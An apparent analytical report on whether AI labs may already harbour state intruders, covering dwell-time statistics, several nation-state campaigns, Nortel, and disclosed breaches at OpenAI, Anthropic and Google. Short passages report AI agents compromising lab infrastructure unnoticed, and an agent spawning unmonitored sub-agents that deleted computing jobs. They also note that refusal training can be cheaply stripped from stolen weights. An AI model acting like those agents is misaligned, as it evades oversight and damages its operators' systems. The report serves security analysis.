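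These figures concern the cost of using models, and other estimates are much lower. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the posted prices of 3,208 models, adjusted for quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. At that rate, AI becomes about four times cheaper over two years, compared with 169 times at Roodman and Bye's rate. The gap arises partly because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu measured prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. For a thief who needs long, difficult tasks done, a stolen model might therefore remain worth using for longer than the 13-fold figure suggests.

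The cost of training matters more to a thief who wants to avoid building a model, and the evidence on it is older. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range: five to 14 months). At that rate, computing that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million two years later, even if chips became no cheaper. The estimate excludes failed experiments and researchers' salaries. Its data end in 2023, so the current rate could be quite different.

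Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. On those measures, weights stolen in 2024 would have given a thief little advantage by the end of 2025 over models anyone could download. Test scores don't capture everything that makes a model useful, so the real gap may be longer.

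Stolen methods are harder to assess because they have no market price. Much of the hardware and software information Ding copied from Google in 2022 and 2023 has probably been superseded, but the ideas behind a design can remain useful after the design is obsolete.

If secrets lose value quickly, continuing access matters much more than an old theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's secrets lose half their value every six months and that an intruder copies them at a steady rate. After two years, the intruder's collection is worth about as much as eight months of fresh secrets, because most of the older material is out of date. Starting a year earlier would have added less than half a month. A year after eviction, the collection would be worth about two months of fresh secrets. For secrets of this kind, evicting the intruder and waiting removes most of the intruder's advantage,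 so hardening late is less harmful than the fourth premise suggests.

### What a thief can do in the meantime

The calculation above includes only the collection's remaining value, not what the thief has already done with it. If a stolen model's usefulness halves every six months, the thief gets half of its total use in the first six months, possibly before the lab has noticed the theft.

A thief who has enough chips can run stolen weights on the day they arrive. Nobody at the lab can suspend the thief's account, limit the thief's requests or see what they are for. The thief also avoids any filters that the lab runs on separate computers. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, because the thief can train it further. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from a large Llama 2 model, using a single graphics processor. If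 the stolen model helps somebody build a weapon or break into a power company, the damage remains even after the model becomes obsolete.

The thief can also use the stolen model to improve other models, by having it write code, design experiments or produce training examples. The stolen weights may be obsolete in a year, but some of their value will have passed into models the thief built with them. This would matter most if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. It would matter less to a thief that already had a model nearly as good, or that had too few chips to run many copies.

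A thief can also use stolen weights to discover secrets that stay valuable. The cryptographic weaknesses came to light while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models, so a thief with the same models could try to find them again without stealing the researchers' notes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that an adversary with these discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data. A state that has spent years recording encrypted traffic might need only a month with the right model to find a way to decrypt it, even if the weights quickly lost value afterwards.

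The same discoveries suggest that a thief may sometimes take only what it would have found anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, so a state with strong models of its own might find them too. An early theft would still give it more time to read new traffic before everyone had changed their encryption. But the OPM records included 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which no research would have revealed.

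## How long intruders stay and what a clean search proves

A lab can evict an intruder only if it knows or suspects that one is there. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, is therefore a rough guide to how long an early intrusion could continue while the lab improves its defences. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the breaches the firm investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 2011 Mandiant's median was 416 days.

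The 14-day figure is weak evidence of how long patient state intruders, the ones that worry leading labs most, stay in a network. A lab therefore can't rely on it to assume that anyone who broke in two years ago has been found.

### What the 14-day median leaves out

The median covers both attackers who want to be noticed and others who don't. A ransomware gang has to announce itself because it demands money after locking a victim's files or threatening to publish them. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. The median was also 122 days for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs.

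A median also doesn't reflect how long the longest cases last, because it is the middle value. If every espionage case that lasted more than 14 days had lasted ten years, the overall median would still have been 14 days.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, suggests that the median stay rose from 11 to 14 days because attackers got better at evading defences. The full report explains the rise more simply, by the many espionage and North Korean cases Mandiant handled. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. This change in the mix could have raised the median even if each kind of attacker was as easy to find as before.

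The 122-day figure is more relevant to an AI lab, but it still covers only discovered intrusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 spies enter 100 companies on the same day. Over the next two years the companies find 40 of them, after a median of eight months. Anyone compiling statistics at that point would report that eight-month median. But the other 60 spies are still undiscovered, so the median for all 100 must be more than two years, and nobody can calculate it yet.

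Some undetected intruders stay for a long time, while others take what they want in a week, delete their tools and leave. Dwell-time statistics omit both groups, so the true figure could be longer or shorter than the reported one. The statistics also don't show how many intruders are in either group, so they are poor evidence about whether a particular lab has one.

### BRICKSTORM

Suspected Chinese spies have used the BRICKSTORM implant against American law firms, technology companies and software providers. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues found in *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025) that the intruders stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days before discovery. This figure is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median.

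The group put BRICKSTORM on network appliances and the servers that run virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. Like the owners of the Cisco firewalls, the victims couldn't run ordinary security software on most of this equipment, and many organisations don't keep a full list of the equipment they own. In at least two cases the intruders used a management server to clone important virtual machines, such as the one that stores everybody's login details. They could then read the clone's disk without switching the clone on, so its security software never started. In the log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder deleted the clone within half an hour of creating it.

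Several of the group's habits would make a search come up empty:

- It usually worked through one implant and kept two or more others in reserve.
- Investigators never saw it use the same internet address or the same copy of the malware at two victims, so a list of signs from one case would not expose it in the next.
- In one case it planted a new implant after the victim had started investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months away. Anyone watching the network for suspicious traffic in the meantime would have seen none from that implant.
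- In several cases BRICKSTORM was no longer on the machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

As in the SolarWinds case, many victims' logs didn't go back to the original break-in, so some intruders may have been inside longer than anyone can show. Without those logs, victims also can't tell what the intruders took. Mandiant warns that these victims may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than actually happened.

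The known victims are probably not the only ones. When Mandiant released a tool for finding BRICKSTORM, its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that he had "no doubt" organisations would use the company's tools and find evidence of compromise. He expected some of these intrusions to be ongoing and others to have ended, according to CyberScoop.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

US agencies have reported even longer stays by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into power, water, transport and communications companies. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, described signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks "for at least five years".

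The agencies believe that Volt Typhoon wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. It can therefore do almost nothing for years and still succeed. Once inside, it rarely uses malware and relies mainly on valid credentials and the administrative tools already on the network. It also returns for fresh credentials, and at one victim it probably copied the database of user passwords from three servers over four years. Changing passwords between those visits might have locked the group out of some accounts, but only until it copied the database again.

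Volt Typhoon also makes its connections hard to trace. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports on an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. Since late 2023, the group has reached its targets through short chains of hacked routers and other devices, and it can build a new chain in under two minutes. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, but its lead researcher cautioned that the findings were not "a complete census" of the group's activity. A company that searches its records for addresses the group used last month may find nothing because the group has since switched to new ones.

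Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, spied on telecoms companies, and in the US it reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The campaign became public in 2024, and the FBI has since acknowledged that the intrusions began in 2019 or earlier. These dates cover the whole campaign, so they don't show that any one company had an intruder for five years.

Officials have never agreed publicly on whether the group is gone. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that the FBI and CISA had no timeline for removing it in December 2024. The following year Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in the networks. He said in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official* that the longer hackers have a foothold, the more ways they can create to stay. Containment limits what intruders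 can reach but doesn't remove them, and dormant intruders leave defenders little activity to detect.

In December 2025, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still hearing conflicting assessments of whether the Salt Typhoon hackers had been removed. "I believe they're still inside," he said, adding that the parts of government that disagreed had not shown him they were right (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell has criticized the carriers for providing no evidence that they removed the intruders (Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*). Full removal was still unconfirmed in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in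 perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026).

Some of this disagreement may come from different standards of proof. An agency that has seen no recent theft can reasonably think the hackers have left, but a senator who wants proof that they are gone will probably never get it.

### How much a clean search should reassure a lab

A lab that searches and finds nothing can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that it still has an intruder. Take the invented lab from the start of the argument, which had weak security for four years and a 59% chance of an intruder. Suppose its search would find an intruder 60% of the time and would never mistake innocent activity for one.

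Out of 1,000 such labs, on average 590 would have an intruder and 410 would not. The search would find the intruder in 354 of the 590 and miss it in the other 236. It would also find nothing in the 410 labs without an intruder, so 646 labs would get a clean result, and 236 of them, or 37%, would still have an intruder.

In general, if p is the chance of an intruder before the search and d is the chance that the search would find one, then

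P(intruder, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The answer depends heavily on how good the search is. The last column shows a lab that had good security throughout the same four years, with a 2% chance of entry each year.

| Chance that the search would find an intruder | Chance of an intruder after a clean search, starting from 59% | Starting from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 6% |
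| 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 2% |
| 90% | 13% | 1% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

To bring the chance below 5%, the lab that hardened late would need a search that finds at least 96% of intruders, while the other lab would need one that finds only 40%.

Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches, each with a 60% chance of finding an intruder who is there, both found nothing, the chance that one is present would fall from 59% to 19%. But suppose the first search succeeds 60% of the time because it always finds intruders on laptops and servers and never finds those on network devices. The chance would then stay at 37% no matter how many times the lab repeated the search with the same tools. A lab would learn more from checking firewalls and old backups than from scanning its laptops again.

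A search can also be much better at finding some kinds of intruder than others, which a single detection rate doesn't show. Suppose that 340 of the 590 intruders are criminals, of whom the search finds 90%, and 250 are state spies, of whom it finds 20%. The search still finds about 60% of intruders overall, but it misses 34 criminals and 200 spies. A clean result raises the chance that a lab has a spy from 25% to 31%, because the search has mostly ruled out criminals and, in this example, no lab has both kinds of intruder. If criminals and spies broke in independently, a clean result would lower the chance to 21%. Either way, a clean result from a search that is good at finding criminals should only slightly change a lab's estimate of the chance that it has a spy.

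Nobody knows how often searches find intruders from the best state groups, because the intruders they miss can't be counted. A lab can roughly estimate this rate by having a trusted team plant harmless implants and counting how many the searchers find. The estimate may be too high, since the team can plant only the kinds of implant it knows how to make.

T-Mobile's experience with Salt Typhoon shows how hard it is to judge a search, even afterwards. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security team spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity. When the team traced the hackers to a system in a data centre near Seattle, security chief Jeff Simon and three colleagues cut the system's cable.

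Simon told Jessica Lyons of The Register, a technology news site, that the hackers were active for fewer than ten days. If he is right, most of the searches during the months without a discovery found nothing because there was nobody to find. He was describing his own team's work, however, and could count only the activity that the team had detected. A clean search also goes out of date, since an intruder can arrive the day after it ends.

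### Nortel's seven passwords

Finding part of an intrusion can be as misleading as finding nothing. Nortel, which made telephone and internet equipment, discovered in 2004 that passwords had been stolen, changed them and apparently did little else. The Wall Street Journal reported this in February 2012, three years after Nortel went bankrupt.

According to the Journal, intruders had been entering Nortel's network since at least 2000. They used passwords belonging to seven executives, including the chief executive, and over the years copied technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails. In 2004 an employee noticed that a senior executive seemed to be downloading an unusual set of documents. When asked, the executive said he hadn't downloaded them.

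Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2020 that on a Saturday in April 2004, somebody used the login of Nortel's chief executive, Frank Dunn, to send nearly 800 documents to an internet address in Shanghai. The documents included source code and design details for an American communications network. Four days later, Nortel's board dismissed Dunn over an accounting scandal, so the company's leaders had other serious problems to deal with when the investigation of the breach began.

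Nortel changed the seven passwords. About six months later, Brian Shields, a security adviser who had led the internal investigation, saw signs that the intruders still had access. Every month or so, a few computers sent small bursts of data to one of the Shanghai internet addresses used in the earlier thefts. In 2009 investigators found rootkits on company computers. A rootkit is malicious software that hides itself and can give an intruder full control of a machine.

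The bursts of data went to an address the intruders had used before, which suggests that at least one foothold survived the password change, but the same group could have broken in again and reused the address. The rootkits are weaker evidence of survival, because someone could have installed them at any time before 2009. If the same intruders were present throughout, they stayed for about nine years, including five after they were discovered.

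Nortel is a reasonable example of access that outlasted a password change, but not of an implant that survived reimaging. Some retellings of the case include such an implant, but that claim has no clear first-hand source. The discovery of rootkits doesn't support it, because many rootkits are ordinary files that reimaging would erase.

Most of the story comes from Shields, whom Nortel laid off in 2009. The Journal also cited internal documents, but these described an investigation he had led. Mike Zafirovski, who ran the company from 2005, told the newspaper that people who had looked into the break-in did not think it was a real issue. Shields was in a better position than Zafirovski to see the technical evidence, and executives who had done little about a break-in would have reason to play it down. But no independent investigator has published an examination of Nortel's machines or logs,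 so the length of the intrusion is especially uncertain.

Attribution is also uncertain. Shields suspected the Chinese government, while Chinese officials denied involvement in hacking and objected to assigning blame without firm evidence. The data went first to an address in Shanghai, but that doesn't establish who received it, because intruders often route traffic through machines they don't own, as Volt Typhoon does. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker most often suspected of benefiting, has denied involvement.

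### What Nortel's buyers were told

Nortel filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2009 and sold its businesses separately over the next two years. Ericsson bought much of the mobile network business for $1.13 billion. Avaya paid about $900 million for the office telephone systems division, and Ciena bought the optical networking business. In 2011 a group that included Apple and Microsoft bought about 6,000 patents and patent applications for $4.5 billion.

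The Journal reported that Nortel had not told prospective buyers about the intrusion, and that former Nortel employees at Avaya had connected their old laptops to Avaya's network. If any of those laptops still had an implant, the intruders could have gained a foothold in a company they had never attacked. There is no public evidence that this happened.

The sellers may not have thought they were hiding anything important, given Zafirovski's opinion of the investigation. Expectations were also different then, as the US securities regulator did not issue its first guidance on disclosing cyber risks until October 2011, after the main sales. A buyer today would probably ask more questions, but a seller can only report what it knows. An AI lab that acquires a start-up and connects the two networks takes on any intruders the start-up has missed.

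### Whether espionage ruined the company

Shields came to believe that the intrusion, and Nortel's failure to respond properly, had contributed to the company's collapse. This is plausible, because an equipment maker depends on long-term research and confidential bids, and the intruders reportedly had access to both. During the same period, Huawei and other rivals were winning customers with cheaper products.

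The timing makes it hard to treat espionage as the main cause of Nortel's collapse. By Shields's account, the intrusions may have begun only in 2000, and a rival would have needed time to turn stolen designs into products. Nortel's shares fell from a peak of more than C$120 in the summer of 2000 to less than C$1 by the autumn of 2002. The company lost $27 billion in 2001, largely because telecoms firms had stopped buying equipment and the start-ups it had bought at the height of the boom were worth far less than it had paid. Lucent, its large American competitor, suffered a similar collapse at the same time.

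The accounting scandal then damaged Nortel further. The company had to correct its published results repeatedly, and it agreed to pay shareholders about $2.4 billion in cash and shares to settle their lawsuits. An Ontario judge acquitted Dunn and two other former executives of fraud in 2013, but the company had long since lost money, managers and its reputation because of the scandal.

Academic studies of Nortel's failure concentrate on management. In a 2009 *Journal of Business Ethics* paper, Fogarty, Magnan and colleagues examined how executives' pay and weak oversight encouraged decisions that supported the share price. In 2014 a University of Ottawa team led by Jonathan Calof published a study based on interviews with customers and former managers. It described a company that had become too inflexible to adapt after the crash, and customers who stopped buying because they doubted Nortel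 would survive.

Interviews like these can understate the harm from espionage, because a customer knows that a rival offered a lower price but not whether the rival had read Nortel's bid. Proving greater harm would require evidence that a stolen document reached a competitor and influenced a product or an offer, and no such evidence is public. Most likely, Nortel was already failing for other reasons and the theft made its position worse by an amount nobody can measure.

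## What is publicly known about intrusions at AI labs

The public learned about Nortel's intruders eight years after the company did, so a short public record of intrusions at AI labs would not be surprising. The argument for early security depends on the premise that capable attackers enter a lab before it strengthens its defences, and some evidence on this is public. In a few cases, a lab or its staff have confirmed an intrusion. In others, researchers have shown that an attacker could get in. Outside assessors have also rated the labs' defences, and a few people have claimed, on evidence that nobody else can check, that spies are already inside the labs.

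Two of the best-known cases, Ding's thefts from Google and the recorder in OpenAI's meeting room, involve people who already worked at those companies. Few confirmed cases involve outsiders.

### The theft from OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how the company designed its technology. Two people familiar with the incident told this to The New York Times, whose story also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They said the details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, and that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

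The hacker therefore got no weights, but a staff forum is a good place to find algorithmic secrets. A rival that could already train large models might have learned more from a month of the forum's discussions than from a copy of GPT-4.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the theft in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. According to the Times, they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. After the Times reported the theft in July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman acknowledged the incident and said the company had dealt with it.

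The executives may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but their evidence is not public, and neither is how the hacker got in or how long they stayed. If a private individual could read the forum, a state intelligence service probably could have too, and it would have had more use for what it found. But that is an inference about how weak OpenAI's defences were in early 2023, and no public evidence shows that a state exploited them.

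Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes an expert who warned that more sophisticated attackers might plant stealthy backdoors in AI companies to disrupt or shut down their operations later. Volt Typhoon has prepared for similar disruption at power and water companies. The expert did not claim that anyone had found such a backdoor at OpenAI.

### TanStack

The other confirmed intrusion at OpenAI came through free software. Programmers build products partly from components other people publish, so an attacker who tampers with a popular component can reach everyone who downloads it. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP tampered with 84 versions of TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*.

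The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it then looked for credentials in a few internal code repositories that the two employees could open. It sent the attackers what OpenAI called "limited credential material" and, as far as the company could tell, nothing else.

The same repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. Phones and computers use these certificates to check that an app really comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the matching keys could make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI described its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted", but did not say whether anyone had copied them.

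The company's response focused more on removing the attackers' access than on patching flaws. It isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions, and replaced every credential in the affected repositories, not just those it knew the attackers had taken. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensic firm. The company found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or that the attackers had returned.

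OpenAI published its statement on 13 May but set the cancellation of its old Mac certificate for 12 June, because Macs might refuse to open apps signed with a cancelled certificate and users needed time to update. Until then, it reduced the risk by blocking new notarization, the Apple approval that a Mac checks for before opening a downloaded app. During those 30 days, a fake app could have run only if the user overrode the Mac's warning. OpenAI said it would cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

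OpenAI had already been strengthening its defences against this kind of attack. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another software component (unrelated to the news site), it began introducing, in phases, settings that reject a new component until it has been public for a minimum time. By then, someone has often noticed any malware. The two employees' devices had not yet received the settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

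The attack affected many companies, and there is no sign that TeamPCP was after OpenAI in particular. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a patient spy could do. If OpenAI's account is right, the company removed the attackers quickly enough that the intrusion caused little lasting harm.

### Contractors with an Anthropic key

Anthropic has confirmed a case of unauthorised access that involved no malware. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in the platform they used and obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. The unauthorised access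 was possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026, but by then the problem had gone on for weeks without its knowledge.

The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not enter Anthropic's core networks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried most that somebody might have used the key for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. If distillation had happened, cancelling the key would not have recovered the answers.

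Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in how it had granted access to its models. About 50,000 people had used the models through these contractor platforms, and outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. The company wrote that, before April 2026, a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. This is much less access than someone would need to copy the weights, but still more than a lab would want to give a stranger.

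### A break-in by researchers

In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI. A successful break-in is stronger evidence of a weakness than any rating, because it shows that at least one route was open at the time. It doesn't show whether anyone had used that route earlier.

To find out whether intruders exploited a weakness before it was fixed, a lab has to search its logs back to the date when the weakness first appeared. The logs may not go back that far, as was the case for many victims of the SolarWinds intrusion.

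### Slow detection

A lab can evidently record the signs of an intrusion without recognising them. In 2026, OpenAI's own test agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and went unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

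In a smaller failure at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, whereas a human spy on the same computers would have been careful not to delete anything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

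These cases make it hard to argue that a lab would surely have noticed an intruder by now, though a lab's tools for catching hackers may work better than its newer tools for watching AI agents.

### How outsiders rate the labs

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which is not meant to stop states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. These accounts may all describe labs that have most of the SL3 measures but lack a few.

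Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to doubt the exact rating. Whether a lab meets SL3 depends on details such as who can copy the weights and how often the lab checks its devices. An outsider can easily miss a control that exists or credit one that doesn't work. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

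But Anthropic agrees with the reviewers about states. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats two kinds of attacker as outside the scope of the company's protections for model weights: states that use a new combination of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and sophisticated insiders. It adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers, though Anthropic has direct knowledge only of its own security and can only estimate that of its rivals.

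In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic applied the term "sophisticated insider" to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it would include an engineer who joined before the company introduced strict vetting, still works with the weights and secretly reports to someone else.

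*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also lists ten controls that protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access. The report states that Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version, but it does not identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable because the caveats could help an attacker find gaps, but it leaves outsiders with little basis for judging the controls.

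*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argues that a lab's weights can be no more secure than the companies whose data centres hold them. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public statement of safety commitments, to resist corporate spies at those companies, and the essay argues that it probably cannot. The point about data centres is sound, but whether Anthropic is breaking its promise depends on arrangements with its suppliers that are mostly not public. Anthropic accepts that its suppliers' security is uneven and expects the problem to grow as it uses more of them.

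These ratings describe recent defences, while the first premise is about earlier ones, which were probably weaker. Anthropic introduced its current standard for protecting weights in May 2025. Its previous standard was aimed mainly at opportunistic attackers. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and concluded that some leading labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. *Closing the AI Security Gap* was more favourable and put the leading companies broadly at SL3.

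Even if the favourable ratings are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have probably never had defences that could reliably stop a state. A state could therefore have broken in at any time in the companies' history, and still could. Most of the security upgrades that such an intruder would have to survive are yet to be made.

### The claim that China is already inside

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Gladstone AI founders Jeremie and Edouard Harris, goes much further. It says that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them.

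The report is based on more than 100 interviews and was published with parts redacted. According to TIME, an unredacted version had circulated in the White House. The report's sources lend it some credibility, since former state hackers know what an intelligence service can do to a company with a start-up's defences, and lab employees know how weak those defences were. A source who knew of a real Chinese operation would also probably refuse to let anyone publish the details, so the redactions are what one would expect if the claim were true.

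The redactions are also what one would expect if the evidence were thin, because readers can't judge the strength of a passage they can't see. Nor are the hundred interviews independent observations, since people in a small industry hear the same rumours. The public evidence concerns weaknesses. TIME reported that former OpenAI researchers had told the authors about two vulnerabilities, one of which went unfixed for months after being reported on an internal Slack channel. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. An unfixed vulnerability makes an intrusion more likely, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

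The paper also promoted a policy. It assessed what a secure, government-backed AI project would need, and its claim that every lab is compromised makes existing arrangements look worse, though this doesn't make the claim false.

"Penetrated" could mean several things. It could mean that a Chinese service pays one junior employee for gossip, or that it can copy the weights whenever it likes. Only some kinds of penetration would survive a security upgrade. Cutting the junior employee's access might end the first kind, while ending the second could require rebuilding the identity system.

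The word "all" also makes the claim much harder to support. US intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%, although Harris and Harris may have meant it less precisely. Suppose there are five leading labs and a break-in at one doesn't affect the chance of a break-in at another. The chance for each lab would have to be 99% for there to be a 95% chance that China has penetrated all five, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. If the chance for each were 80%, there would be only a 33% chance that China had penetrated all five, but a 99.97% chance that it had penetrated at least one.

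The chances are not independent, because the labs face the same attackers and have had similar weaknesses. This brings the two figures closer together. But someone who is not convinced that China has got into every lab could still reasonably believe that it has got into one or two.

### What public silence is worth

No government, lab or outside investigator has publicly confirmed that a state kept a foothold in a leading AI lab's network. This is reassuring only to the extent that such intrusions become public.

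Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks it equally likely that spies have entered all five labs or none of them. If each intrusion had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the chance that all five would remain secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Hearing nothing should then lower the observer's estimate that the spies got in from 50% to 37%. If each intrusion had a 50% chance, all five would remain secret only 3% of the time, and the estimate should fall to about 3%.

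The lower publicity rate is more realistic because RAND's interviewees knew of many state attacks that had never become public. OpenAI kept even the forum theft private for more than a year. A lab might also never detect a spy's intrusion, and so have nothing to disclose. A lab can learn more than the public by searching its own systems, but a search that finds nothing has the limits already described.

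Weak defences do not prove that a state got in. A state also needs a reason to take the risk, and it may have had easier ways to get what it wanted, such as reading published research, hiring former lab employees, downloading open models, or training its own models on the answers of a leading one. According to the security blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report, stealing the weights will become comparatively more attractive as the company closes off the easier routes. By the same reasoning, a state may have had less incentive to steal them in 2023 than it does now.

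The public record therefore partly supports the first premise. Outsiders have got into AI labs, in one case before the recent security upgrades, and a capable state could probably have done the same. It is unknown whether one did, and whether it is still there. There isn't enough evidence to replace the invented 20% yearly chance of entry in the earlier worked example with a measured figure, so a lab deciding how much to spend looking for old intruders has to choose its own number.

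## Google's redesign after Operation Aurora

Google is the strongest example of a company recovering from an early intrusion. In 2009 hackers operating from China broke into its network and stole source code. Google then spent more than a decade changing how its employees reach internal systems, so that access to the office network would be much less useful to an attacker.

### What the intruders reached

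Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against dozens of companies that ran from about mid-2009 until at least December. The security firm McAfee named it after a word in a file path inside the malware. The attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft did not fix the flaw until 21 January 2010, so until then even a fully patched computer was vulnerable.

Google discovered the intrusion on 14 December 2009, according to Android Authority's summary of Google's own documentary about it. A book excerpt in Literary Hub describes an intern noticing an alarm and assuming that another intern had caused it. Google had only just installed the alarm system, and most of its alarms were false. An intruder who left before the installation would not have set one off.

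Google's *A new approach to China*, published on 12 January 2010, confirmed that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and that attackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It found that the attackers had reached only two accounts and had seen subject lines and details such as the account creation date, but no messages. Outsiders had also been reading dozens of other activists' accounts, which Google attributed to phishing or malware on the users' computers.

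Adobe, Akamai, Juniper and Rackspace also confirmed that the attackers had targeted them. Most victims never came forward. Investigators at one unnamed Silicon Valley company found signs of intrusions going back more than two years.

Google did not disclose what the intruders had stolen. Markoff (2010), in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, reported that they had taken the source code of Gaia, Google's single sign-on system for users and employees. His account of the theft rests on one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation, and Google declined to comment on it. It has four stages:

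1. An employee in China clicked a link in an instant message, which gave the intruders control of that employee's computer.
2. From there they reached the computers of Gaia's developers in California. They seemed to know the developers' names already, perhaps from an internal staff directory.
3. They gained control of the repository where the developers kept their code.
4. They copied the code to machines at Rackspace, a web-hosting company, after which investigators lost track of it.

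The theft took less than two days. The intruders apparently did not get users' passwords, but they could study the code for flaws that Google had missed. Experts told Markoff that the intruders might also have wanted to put a backdoor into Gaia, but that this would have been extremely difficult, especially once Google knew about the theft.

The other serious claim came three years later, when current and former US officials said the intruders had reached a database with years of information about surveillance targets (Nakashima, 2013, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*). The same report in The Japan Times (2013) mentions court orders that could have revealed which Chinese agents with Gmail accounts the US was investigating. The officials did not know how much the intruders had learned. Google's 2010 statement had not mentioned the database.

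### How Google built BeyondCorp

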